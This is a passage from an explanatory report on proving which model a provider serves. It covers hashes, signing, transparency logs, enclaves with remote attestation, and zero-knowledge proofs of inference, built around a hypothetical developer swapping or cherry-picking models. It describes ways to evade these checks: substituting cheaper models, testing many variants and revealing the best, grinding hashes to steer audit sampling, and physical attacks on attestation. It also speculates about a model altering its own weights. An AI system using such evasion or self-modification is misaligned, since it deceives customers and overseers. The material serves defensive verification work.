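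Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, tested what happens when a list is incomplete. They built small AI systems from six components, recorded each component's hash in a manifest, and then changed one component at a time. Based on outputs alone, simple scoring rules accepted 88.6 percent of the altered systems' answers, and a stronger judge, GPT-5-nano, accepted 94.1 percent. Comparing hashes flagged every altered system, which was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had changed only components on the list.

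A further test involved changes the manifest did not cover. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 altered a third of the outputs, and adding an instruction through the chat template altered 77.5 percent, but every hash still matched. Rewording the system prompt without changing its meaning, or installing a minor software update, broke the match but changed none of the system's decisions. These tests used 120 tasks each and fairly small models, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. Hashes in those systems will still detect only changes to the components they cover, whether or not the changes affect behavior. After a mismatch, a person has to find out whether the change matters, and separate hashes for each component show that person where to look.

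The sampling rule usually gets too little attention. Without it, someone who reruns a query and gets a different word can't tell whether chance or a different model caused the difference. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking answers by recomputing them, asks providers to disclose their sampling procedure and let customers set the random seed for each request. The core sampling code is typically only a few dozen lines long.

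A subtler problem is that companies often sign the full-precision weights while people run a quantized file made from them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GGUF is a popular format for running models on personal computers. They checked whether an outsider could rebuild the quantized file exactly from what its publisher disclosed. None of the 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that the rebuild may depend on, partly because the format has no field for them.

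Those details matter because quantization searches for the best scaling factor for each small group of weights. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice, which can change the result of the search. Two honest people can therefore start with the same weights and end with different files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of information, but they could reproduce only one from that information alone. After they added the missing arithmetic setting and the precision chosen for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. The result of zero out of 198 therefore reflects incomplete disclosure, and better records would fix much of the problem.

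Signing the quantized file would prove who released it, but not that it came from the original weights. Even a perfect rebuild would only show the hospital using Tern that the four-bit version came from the weights Larch tested in spring, not that it still refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests. Larch should commit to the file it serves and run the tests on that file.

### Signing a model

Model publishers already have a standard way to do part of this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model's package with its hash, allows optional notes, and covers the whole list with one digital signature. Unlike a bare hash, a signature gives evidence of who published the value. The foundation's signing software accepts models of any size and format. Publishers can sign with company-issued certificates, their own keys, or Sigstore, a free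 service that ties a signature to an online identity so that developers don't have to manage long-lived keys.

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users can verify the weights, configuration files and tokenizer as one unit before they run the model. This check protects against tampering between the publisher and the user, which is a danger when a model passes through several companies.

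A commitment doesn't help much when the user never receives the model files. The hospital calls Tern through an API and has nothing to hash. Customers using open-weight models are often in the same position, because large models are expensive to run and many customers rent access from a host. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that the smallest recommended setup for one configuration of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, uses 16 data-center GPUs. In an individual draft proposal for an internet standard, which has not been adopted, Sharif writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data.

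### Tested, running, or merely committed

A commitment to Tern fixes which weights Larch can later reveal as the committed ones. It doesn't show that anyone has tested those weights or that any server has loaded them, so Larch could publish a valid commitment and still serve a cheaper model. Linking the commitment to a running server requires secure hardware, a mathematical proof or a replay check, and linking it to a test requires a trustworthy record of the test.

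A company can also exploit commitments without breaking any of them. Suppose Larch trains twenty variants of Tern, commits to each one, tests them all, and opens only the commitment to the variant that scores best. Binding holds for all twenty, and the variant Larch reveals matches its test report. But if an unsafe variant passes the test by luck one time in twenty, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty unsafe variants passes is 64 percent. Hiding makes this worse, because nobody outside Larch can tell what the other nineteen commitments contain, or even that they exist if Larch never published them.

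A *transparency log* makes the other attempts visible. The log's operator stores entries as the leaves of a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root with a timestamp. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes prove that an entry is present. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator could show one tree to regulators and another to customers, so independent monitors need to compare signed roots. Google recommends Sigstore for models partly because it records signatures in a public log, which prevents a publisher from quietly giving different users different models.

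For Tern, each log entry would need Larch's signature, a timestamp and a stated purpose, such as "candidate for the June release". A test report would count only if it named an entry that Larch had made before the test. If the log listed twenty candidates and the system card mentioned only one, readers could ask about the other nineteen. Larch could still refuse to answer, and the log wouldn't show what happened in tests that Larch never registered.

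The order of events also needs separate evidence, because a timestamp shows when Larch registered the model but not when it first ran the test. An outside evaluator can establish the order by withholding the questions until the model's entry appears in the log. The evaluator might also commit to the test set beforehand, so that it can't change the questions either. Private testing before registration then does little harm, because however Larch chose the variant, any luck it had on old questions won't carry over to new ones.

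### Publishing a hash now and the model later

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026), a proposal from August 2026, combines several of these ideas. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, had helped SpaceXAI prepare the release of the recommendation engine behind X's "For You" feed. Publishing the engine's weights alone could have helped fraudsters and would not have shown which system the company was running. Tang compares AI models with operating systems, whose makers can give each component a hash so that outsiders can confirm they have the same build.

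The plan has three steps. First, the developer publishes an identity hash as part of each deployed snapshot's name and runs the model deterministically, so the same query always produces the same answer. Second, the developer runs the system-card evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, the secure hardware used for attested inference, and keeps an unalterable record with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs. Third, the developer places a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a release schedule. Tang suggests releasing the copy once public models exceed it on every risk that developers track. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

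The developer commits to the model on the day of deployment and opens the commitment once the model has become relatively harmless. Unlike a hash alone, the recorded evaluation provides evidence that someone tested this model and that the transcripts are complete. A developer could still record twenty evaluations and publish only one, because the outline doesn't call for a public log of every attempt, though adding one would take little effort.

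Escrow is the most demanding part because someone has to guard a copy of extremely valuable weights, possibly for years, and someone has to decide when public models have overtaken it on every risk. Tang's short essay doesn't specify who would do either job. The developer should not make the decision, because it will want to delay the release and has the best information about the risks. The escrow holder can hash the copy on the first day, before any release, to confirm that it matches the published identity.

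The eventual release would also let customers check the live service. The hospital could save a few hundred prompts and Tern's answers now, then rerun the prompts on the released copy. If the answers differed, the hospital would have evidence that Larch had served something else. That evidence would come years too late to help the patients, but the prospect of it might deter a company that expects to stay in business. The comparison works only if Larch also committed to the sampling rule, the number format and the serving software, and if someone has kept hardware that can run that software.

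## How can hardware show that the tested model is the one running?

Under an escrow scheme, a customer may wait years to learn which model answered its questions. Secure hardware can provide evidence while the service is running. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from its administrators. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign a report of what software the enclave loaded. Requesting and checking that report from a distance is called *remote attestation*.

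Suppose Larch rents servers with such chips from a cloud company and runs Tern in an enclave. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, the evidence starts at the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

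When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that serves Tern. Together these hashes form the *measurement*. The enclave also creates a new pair of encryption keys. The chip then signs a report containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number the hospital has just sent.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks, which the hospital's software makes before it sends a patient's question. The signature must be valid according to the manufacturer's certificates. The measurement must match a value that the hospital already trusts. The random number must be the one the hospital sent, because otherwise Larch could replay an old report. If all three checks pass, the software encrypts the question with the public key from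 the report, so only that enclave can read it.

This makes it much harder for Larch to route short questions to a smaller model, as it did in June. Only the attested enclave holds the key that decrypts the questions, so a smaller model running elsewhere could not read them. Larch could rewrite the program inside the enclave, but the new program would have a different measurement, and the hospital's software would not connect to it. Even a harmless bug fix would change the measurement, so someone has to review each new version and publish its expected measurement.

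The measurement describes only what the enclave started with. Trask and colleagues note, for example, that if the enclave's software allows remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed its report. The software therefore has to leave out such features, and outsiders need a way to inspect it and confirm that it does.

### Weights that load after startup

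The server reads a large model's weights from disk after the enclave has started. An ordinary measurement covers the program that loads the weights but not the weights themselves. Larch could pass all three of the hospital's checks while serving the four-bit version of Tern.

Tinfoil built its Modelwrap software to close this gap. Modelwrap packs the weights into a read-only disk image and computes the root of a Merkle tree over it. Tinfoil then puts this root hash on the kernel's command line, a list of settings that the core of the operating system receives at startup. Because the measurement includes the command line, the chip's signed report also covers the root hash.

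The Linux tool dm-verity enforces the match. Each time the serving program reads a block of the weights, dm-verity checks the block against the root hash on the command line. If the block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data. The serving program needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity to protect their system files since 2013.

Modelwrap checks every read from the disk, so it catches changes made by whoever controls the host machine after the files arrive. Checking a signature only on arrival would be simpler but would miss those later changes.

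Apart from a little extra storage for the hash tree, Modelwrap's overhead is almost entirely at startup. Tinfoil took a little over 13 minutes to build the image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, and has to do this only once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk with nothing already in memory takes about 80 percent longer with Modelwrap, though a newer version of Linux speeds up such reads by roughly 35 percent. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, Modelwrap adds no delay.

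It also does no more checking at that point, so the guarantee depends on the hardware that isolates the GPU. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights inside an enclave, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Neither a startup measurement nor a check on disk reads would detect such a change, because neither examines the weights after they load.

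Modelwrap also works for secret weights. Larch would build the image itself, and the hospital would see the same root hash every day without seeing the weights. The root hash doesn't cover the system prompt if another server adds it to each request. An accident like Grok's in July 2025, when a code update revived old instructions, would then leave the measurement unchanged, so the code that assembles the prompt also has to run inside a measured enclave.

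### Linking a test score to a single answer

With Modelwrap, the hospital knows that it gets the same weights every day, but not that these weights produced the 96 percent reported in the system card. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents three protocols that link the weights to the test result. In each one, an enclave starts from a public image, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation of both. The other parties check the attestation and then send their files encrypted, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions.

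The first protocol, *prepare*, is optional. The developer sends its full model *M* to the enclave, which produces a quantized version *M*_q and signs a statement containing the hashes of both. Liu and Tsai found that outsiders can rarely rebuild quantized files from what publishers disclose. With this protocol they don't need to, because the signed statement certifies that the enclave made *M*_q from *M*.

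In the *audit* protocol, the developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test code and test data. The enclave runs the test and produces a single result *R*. It then signs a statement that ties *R* to the hashes of the model, the code and the data, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.

The *inference* protocol serves the users. The enclave fetches the earlier statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. When the developer loads a model, the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited one. For each prompt *p* and answer *x*, the enclave then signs

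$$H(M)\;\|\;p\;\|\;x\;\|\;R$$

where *H*(*M*) is the hash of the model and ‖ means that the items are joined together.

If Tern told a patient to double an opioid dose, the hospital would have a signed record showing the question, the answer, and the hash and audit score of the model that gave it, so Larch could not blame a different model. The hospital could also take the record to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

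The record shows that the answer came from a particular attested state, but not that it was the only answer the model could have given, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out. With random sampling, the next patient to ask the same question may get a safe answer. Attestation also does not show that an answer was good, as Bicakci stresses.

The score *R* is a single aggregate, so Tern's 96 percent would still hide the 88 percent for opioids unless the auditor wrote the test code to report each category. Larch could also audit twenty variants and deploy the best. Trask and colleagues cite evidence that one leading developer tested 27 private variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published the top scorer. The log makes such selection harder to hide because the enclave signs and publishes every completed audit. The enclave also publishes an attestation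 before the test begins, and if that were logged too, an abandoned audit would leave a trace.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model *M* and rely on the audit of its quantized version, *M*_q, as a valid approximation. This is the weakest part of the design, because the enclave proves only that *M*_q was made from *M* and doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the researchers' experiment, the quantized model answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the unquantized model 58.9 percent, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

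That experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, quantized to four bits, in an Amazon Nitro enclave on ordinary processors. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversation. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. At those speeds, a 300-token answer takes nearly three minutes in the enclave and 1.5 seconds on the GPU.

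| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Enclave on a CPU | $5.80 |
| Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU without one and about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's figure of 21.7 for the GPU comparison is actually the ratio between the CPU without an enclave and the GPU.) Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

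### What protected GPUs cost now

The overhead has turned out far smaller than that. NVIDIA calls this protection confidential computing and has built it into its GPUs since the Hopper generation, including the newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that an enclave is now typically a whole virtual machine, which removes the tight memory limits of early TEEs.

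Several groups have measured how much confidential computing slows GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covers a single Hopper GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) covers a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs. Verma and Drean (2026) tested both generations for Tinfoil in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, and NVIDIA published its own figures in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

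| Source | GPUs | Cost of protection when serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 (Hopper) | About 21–30% longer waits |
| Verma and Drean | H200 (Hopper), B300 (Blackwell) | From about 1% to over 100% more delay per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 (Blackwell) | 1–3% lower throughput if well configured, 30–40% on stock software |
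| NVIDIA | B300 (Blackwell) | 1–7.5% lower throughput |

The figures differ so much because the slowdown depends on the software. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed, but every message between the processor and the GPU crosses an encrypted link. The processor sends the GPU a separate command for each small piece of work, and Asad and Grunseid found that protection raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of text generation, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence once and replayed it with a single command, that ratio fell to 1.04.

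NVIDIA and Tinfoil both sell protected computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, although Tinfoil published the highest figures in the table. A developer willing to tune its software would probably lose a few percent of performance. This makes performance loss a weaker objection to attested inference, at least for models that fit on one machine.

Very large models are harder to protect because they need many GPUs. NVIDIA offers a mode for Hopper machines that protects eight GPUs together but leaves the links between them unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts those links, again for up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Trask and colleagues still describe evaluation across clusters of many machines as future work.

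A provider whose accelerators lack this protection could instead run the model on ordinary hardware and record the intermediate values at set points between its layers, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The provider sends the customer hashes of those values while the model runs. Later the customer picks blocks of layers at random, and an enclave on a CPU recomputes only those blocks and compares the results. The enclave never has to hold the whole model, and the customer never sees the weights. However, the provider must store the intermediate values, and the check comes after the answer and can miss discrepancies in blocks the customer didn't pick.

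### What companies offer

The largest commercial systems use attestation mainly to keep users' data private. A privacy guarantee requires that the software inside the enclave cannot leak what it reads, whichever model it runs. A company's service can therefore protect privacy very well without providing artifact binding, which requires that a particular model is running.

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders inspect its software. Its Private Cloud Compute service, which began on Apple's own chips in 2024, handles requests too demanding for a phone. In 2026 the company extended it to Google's data centers, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple's devices connect only to software there that Apple has approved. The company promises to publish every compiled program (binary) that the servers run and to give researchers access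 to live machines. An outsider could use this to detect that Apple had changed the software, but Apple does not tie the approved software to any published evaluation of the model.

Google runs Gemini models in a similar service on its own chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes publishing hashes of the application binaries in a ledger before they handle traffic. But the servers checked one another's attestations against internal reference values, and Google was still planning to have outside experts inspect that evidence. Users therefore relied on Google to make the comparison that the hospital makes itself in the Larch example.

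Business customers who reach models through a cloud company's API mostly get less. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered attested inference through its API, although both companies sell the secure machines it needs. Microsoft is an exception. Bicakci describes an Azure service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing its approved versions of the model, serving software and system prompt. That covers much of what the hospital would want to know about the served system, but not how the approved version performed in its tests.

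Anthropic has published a design, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, but no product. In the design, a small trusted program called the loader decrypts the weights and the user's data and passes them to the chips. Most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it freely. A key server releases the decryption keys only to a loader that has proved which code it is running. The loader works with any model architecture, so its measurement would not by itself identify a particular version of Claude. The design protects secrets well, but to make it useful for binding, Anthropic would have to add a hash of the weights and show customers the attestation.

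No frontier developer appears to tie an attestation of its public service to its published evaluations. Google DeepMind has come closest on the testing side. In August 2026 it announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute that used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and a sample of a biology dataset).

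The new pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an H100 GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, used reserved prompts that no model had processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of private prompts. Each side could request the enclave's signed hash before uploading anything, and code ran only after both sides had approved it. The side that launched the enclave could also switch it off, but had no other extra power.

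This kept the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from the evaluators, but it did not show customers that they receive the model AVERI tested. To show that, Google would have to publish the hash of the weights in the enclave and have its public API attest to the same hash. The pilot shows that the first step is feasible with a commercial model, and Tinfoil already does the second for open models. The organizational work may be harder, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

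### Who and what a customer still has to trust

Enclaves reduce the number of parties a customer has to trust, but some remain. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to fake an attestation or read the enclave's data. This in turn assumes that the manufacturer keeps its certification keys safe and that secrets never leak from the chips.

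The customer must also trust the lowest layer of software without being able to check it. The firmware of Intel's and AMD's processors is closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Trask and colleagues find some reassurance in the chips' uniformity: every user of a given chip gets the same firmware, so a cloud company cannot target one customer with a special version. NVIDIA's part of the system is also hard to inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study from IBM and Ohio State University, describes proprietary components and undocumented functions. Apple depends less on any one supplier because it requires attestations from at least two independent vendors' hardware for the most sensitive components.

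For everything above the firmware, a customer needs *reproducible builds*. A measurement is useful only if people can build the same software from its public source code and get the same measurement. The hospital doesn't have to rebuild the software itself. If several organizations do, a single honest one that finds a mismatch can expose a substitution.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini pilot fell short here. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary and it could not inspect all of it. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report, so the pilot required a lot of trust in the company under test. Since June 2026, customers of the environment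 that the pilot used have been able to have Intel verify attestations instead of Google, according to Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*.

Physical security is the most serious concern for binding a model to its tests. Researchers have published a number of attacks on enclaves. Where a vendor can fix the flaw, customers can protect themselves by rejecting any machine whose report shows an outdated version. But researchers with physical access to servers have also defeated attestation, so that a compromised machine could pass as a sound one. Chipmakers have fixed some of these weaknesses in firmware, but Intel and AMD have responded to others by saying that their products are not designed to prevent attacks that require physical access.

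That answer is reasonable for the usual customer, who rents a machine and worries about a curious administrator or another tenant. It is much less reassuring when the company making the claim also owns the building. If Larch, which has the strongest motive to fake an attestation, ran Tern in its own data center, it would have unlimited, unsupervised access to the hardware. Anthropic's design also relies on its cloud providers for physical security. That is acceptable for protecting Claude's weights from thieves, but it would give customers little protection if a provider helped to deceive them.

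Larch's attestation would be more convincing if Larch ran Tern on machines owned and guarded by a company with no stake in Tern's reputation. Apple's arrangement with Google also includes a public ledger of every Google machine in the service, where entries can be added but never changed or removed. If Larch's hosts kept a similar ledger, the hospital could refuse reports from unlisted chips, and an inspector could visit the listed machines.

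## Can a mathematical proof show which weights produced an answer?

Unlike attestation, a *proof of inference* does not depend on a chip that signs a report or on whoever guards the building. Larch would send the hospital a file along with Tern's answer, and a program on an ordinary computer would use the file to check that the committed weights lead to that answer. Larch could not forge the file without breaking the cryptography behind it. The main obstacle is that making the file takes tens of times as much computation as producing the answer.

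### What the proof states

Let *W* be Tern's weights, *x* the whole input, *s* the random seed for sampling, *y* the answer and *F* the model's calculation. Larch has already published a commitment *c* to its weights. It now proves that it knows weights *W* and a salt *r* for which

$$\mathrm{Commit}(W,r)=c \quad\text{and}\quad F(W,x,s)=y$$

An honest Larch can always produce a valid proof (*completeness*), and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (*soundness*). With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the hospital also learns nothing about *W* except that the statement is true. Cryptographers call a short zero-knowledge proof a zkSNARK if it needs no back-and-forth between the two sides.

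The proof shows that Tern gives this answer with this seed, but not that Tern wrote it at the time. Larch therefore must not choose the seed afterward, because it could answer with a cheaper model and then search for a seed that makes Tern give the same short reply.

Checking can be much cheaper than recomputing because most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which has a shortcut that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a server multiplies two small matrices and gets one entry wrong:

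$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad X=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&10\\11&16\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of *Y* should be 15. The checker can detect the error without repeating the multiplication by picking a random vector, say *v* = (3, 7), and comparing *W*(*Xv*) with *Yv*. The results are (82, 138) and (82, 145), so *Y* is wrong. The checker would miss the error only if the second number in *v* were zero. If it draws each number from two billion possible values, the chance of that is one in two billion. For large *n*-by-*n* matrices, the check takes about *n*² steps, while the standard method of multiplying takes about *n*³.

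The hospital can't do this directly because it doesn't have *W*. Proof systems instead have Larch commit to the weights and then open the commitment at a random point, which reveals one random combination of the weights (zero-knowledge systems hide even that). The random numbers usually come from hashing everything Larch has committed to so far, so the hospital doesn't have to take part.

Most of the overhead comes from the intermediate values, because Larch has to commit to those too. It also has to prove that each step other than a multiplication matches an entry in a precomputed table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion table lookups when Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, processes 16,384 tokens.

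### From a test score to a later answer

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use such proofs to connect a model's test results to its later answers. The paper's software converts the model into a list of arithmetic constraints and produces two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. The developer runs the test questions in the usual way and then proves each result. Every proof includes the same hash of the weights, *H*(*W*), and together the proofs form an *evaluation attestation*.

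When a patient later asks Tern a question, Larch returns the answer with a new proof made with the same keys. The hospital checks that the proof contains the *H*(*W*) from the evaluation. The signed statements in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave protocols also link an answer to an evaluation, but here the hospital doesn't have to trust a chip.

The way Larch packages the test proofs affects what the hospital can learn. If Larch publishes them separately, anyone can see each test output, calculate the refusal rate for each drug category and find the 88 percent for opioids. If Larch proves only the overall score, the outputs stay private and the opioid figure is hidden again. South and colleagues describe both options and note that published outputs could help a competitor train a copycat model, but could also help a later auditor find biases the original test was not designed to detect. For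 a safety test, finding those biases seems more important than preventing copying.

To avoid making users wait for proofs, South and colleagues propose a strategy called "predict, then prove". Larch sends the answer immediately and the proof seconds or minutes later. It could also make a proof only when the hospital challenges an answer. If Larch can't produce a proof with the right hash, it fails the challenge. South's team demonstrated the system on small models, including a classifier of handwritten digits and a language model modeled on GPT-2, but the protocol does not depend on the model's size.

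### How many answers to challenge

Suppose Larch secretly uses a cheaper model for a share *q* of the hospital's questions. A randomly chosen answer comes from Tern with probability 1 − *q*. If the hospital challenges *k* answers independently, all of them come from Tern with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance of catching at least one substitution is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.01 and *k* = 300, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If Larch substitutes 1 percent of its answers, 300 challenges therefore have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one substitution, the same chance as sampling 300 blocks of a weight file has of finding an alteration when 1 percent of the blocks are altered. For other small rates, the hospital needs roughly 3/*q* challenges for the same confidence, or about 3,000 if Larch substitutes one answer in a thousand.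 This number hardly depends on how many answers Larch gives, so the hospital needs to check a smaller share of them as traffic grows.

The calculation assumes that Larch has signed each answer before it learns which ones the hospital will challenge. This prevents Larch from using the real Tern only for audited questions, which it could do if it recognized a tester's prompts. The hospital also has to treat a refusal or a lost record as a failure, or Larch would decline the challenges it could not pass.

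Random challenges are effective against repeated substitution but hardly protect an individual patient. If the hospital challenges 300 answers out of a million, any particular answer has a 0.03 percent chance of being checked.

### What proofs cost

*FlashProve-Next* reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, took 803 seconds to prove a pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 on one A100, an older data-center GPU. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token that GPT-2 or Gemma 3 generates, while earlier work covered a single token or one part of the calculation. Systems from the second half of 2026 handle much larger models.

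| System | Model | Hardware | What it proves | Time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13B | One A100 | One pass | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | No |
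| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama-2, 70B | CPU machine with 2 TB of memory | 5 of 163 parts of one run | 1,259 s | No |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Maverick, the model from Meta's leaderboard dispute. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights, and the prover's work depends on the number used.

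Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 with 24 requests in a batch, but only about 17 with a single request. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.8 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model on eight H100s with standard serving software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

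FlashProve proves less than one might infer from these figures. A request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, and by default a proof checks only one token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter one.

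There is unusually good evidence that FlashProve's protocol is sound, because the team proved it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program that runs all match. Users can reduce the risk of a mismatch by using a slow second verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

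A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including each generated token, the stopping rule and the random sampling, whose seed depends on a number the client supplies. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, and proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Some of that difference comes from newer hardware, and Sable doesn't do the extra work of hiding the weights. An outsider could recover the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits open models and checks by auditors the developer trusts.

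A startup called Attestable announced similar speeds in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* relays its figures for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one H100: 53 tokens per second for a 16,000-token sequence and 77 for a batch of four 4,000-token sequences. Attestable's speed is believable because Sable reaches 41 tokens per second on a sequence of similar length with a model of similar size. Its security is harder to judge because, when it published the figures, the company had not disclosed its proof system and outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks.

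Another way to save money is to prove only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* presents Sampled Layerwise Proofs, which apply the idea behind Jin and colleagues' enclave check to proofs. The provider commits to the values between consecutive parts of a run before it learns which parts it must prove. It always proves the first and last parts, which connect the run to the question and the answer. In the Llama-2-70B experiment, it also proved three of the remaining 161. If exactly one of those 161 parts was false, a proof would have a 1.9 percent chance of covering it, and an auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Using a smaller model for the whole answer would be much easier to catch because it would normally make far more than one part false.

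A cheating provider can also manipulate the random choice of parts if a hash of its own commitments determines that choice. It can alter its fabricated values and try again until the hash selects only honestly computed parts. One attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore calls for an auditor or a public source of randomness to determine the choice after the provider has fixed its commitments.

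*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by giving up full proofs. The provider puts the output of every artificial neuron into a Merkle tree. The checker picks an output neuron at random, recomputes it from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the process back to the input. Testing isolated neurons would miss substitutions, because the differences between models in the paper's experiments appeared mostly in the later layers.

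The researchers tested the protocol on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2. Several attempts to forge a convincing record failed, but failed attacks are weaker evidence than a proof that no attack can succeed. The formal guarantee applies only when the substituted model behaves very differently from the original. Larch's four-bit Tern behaves much like the original on most questions, so the guarantee may not cover it. The protocol also reveals some of the weights and internal values.

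### The model in the proof may not be the model in service

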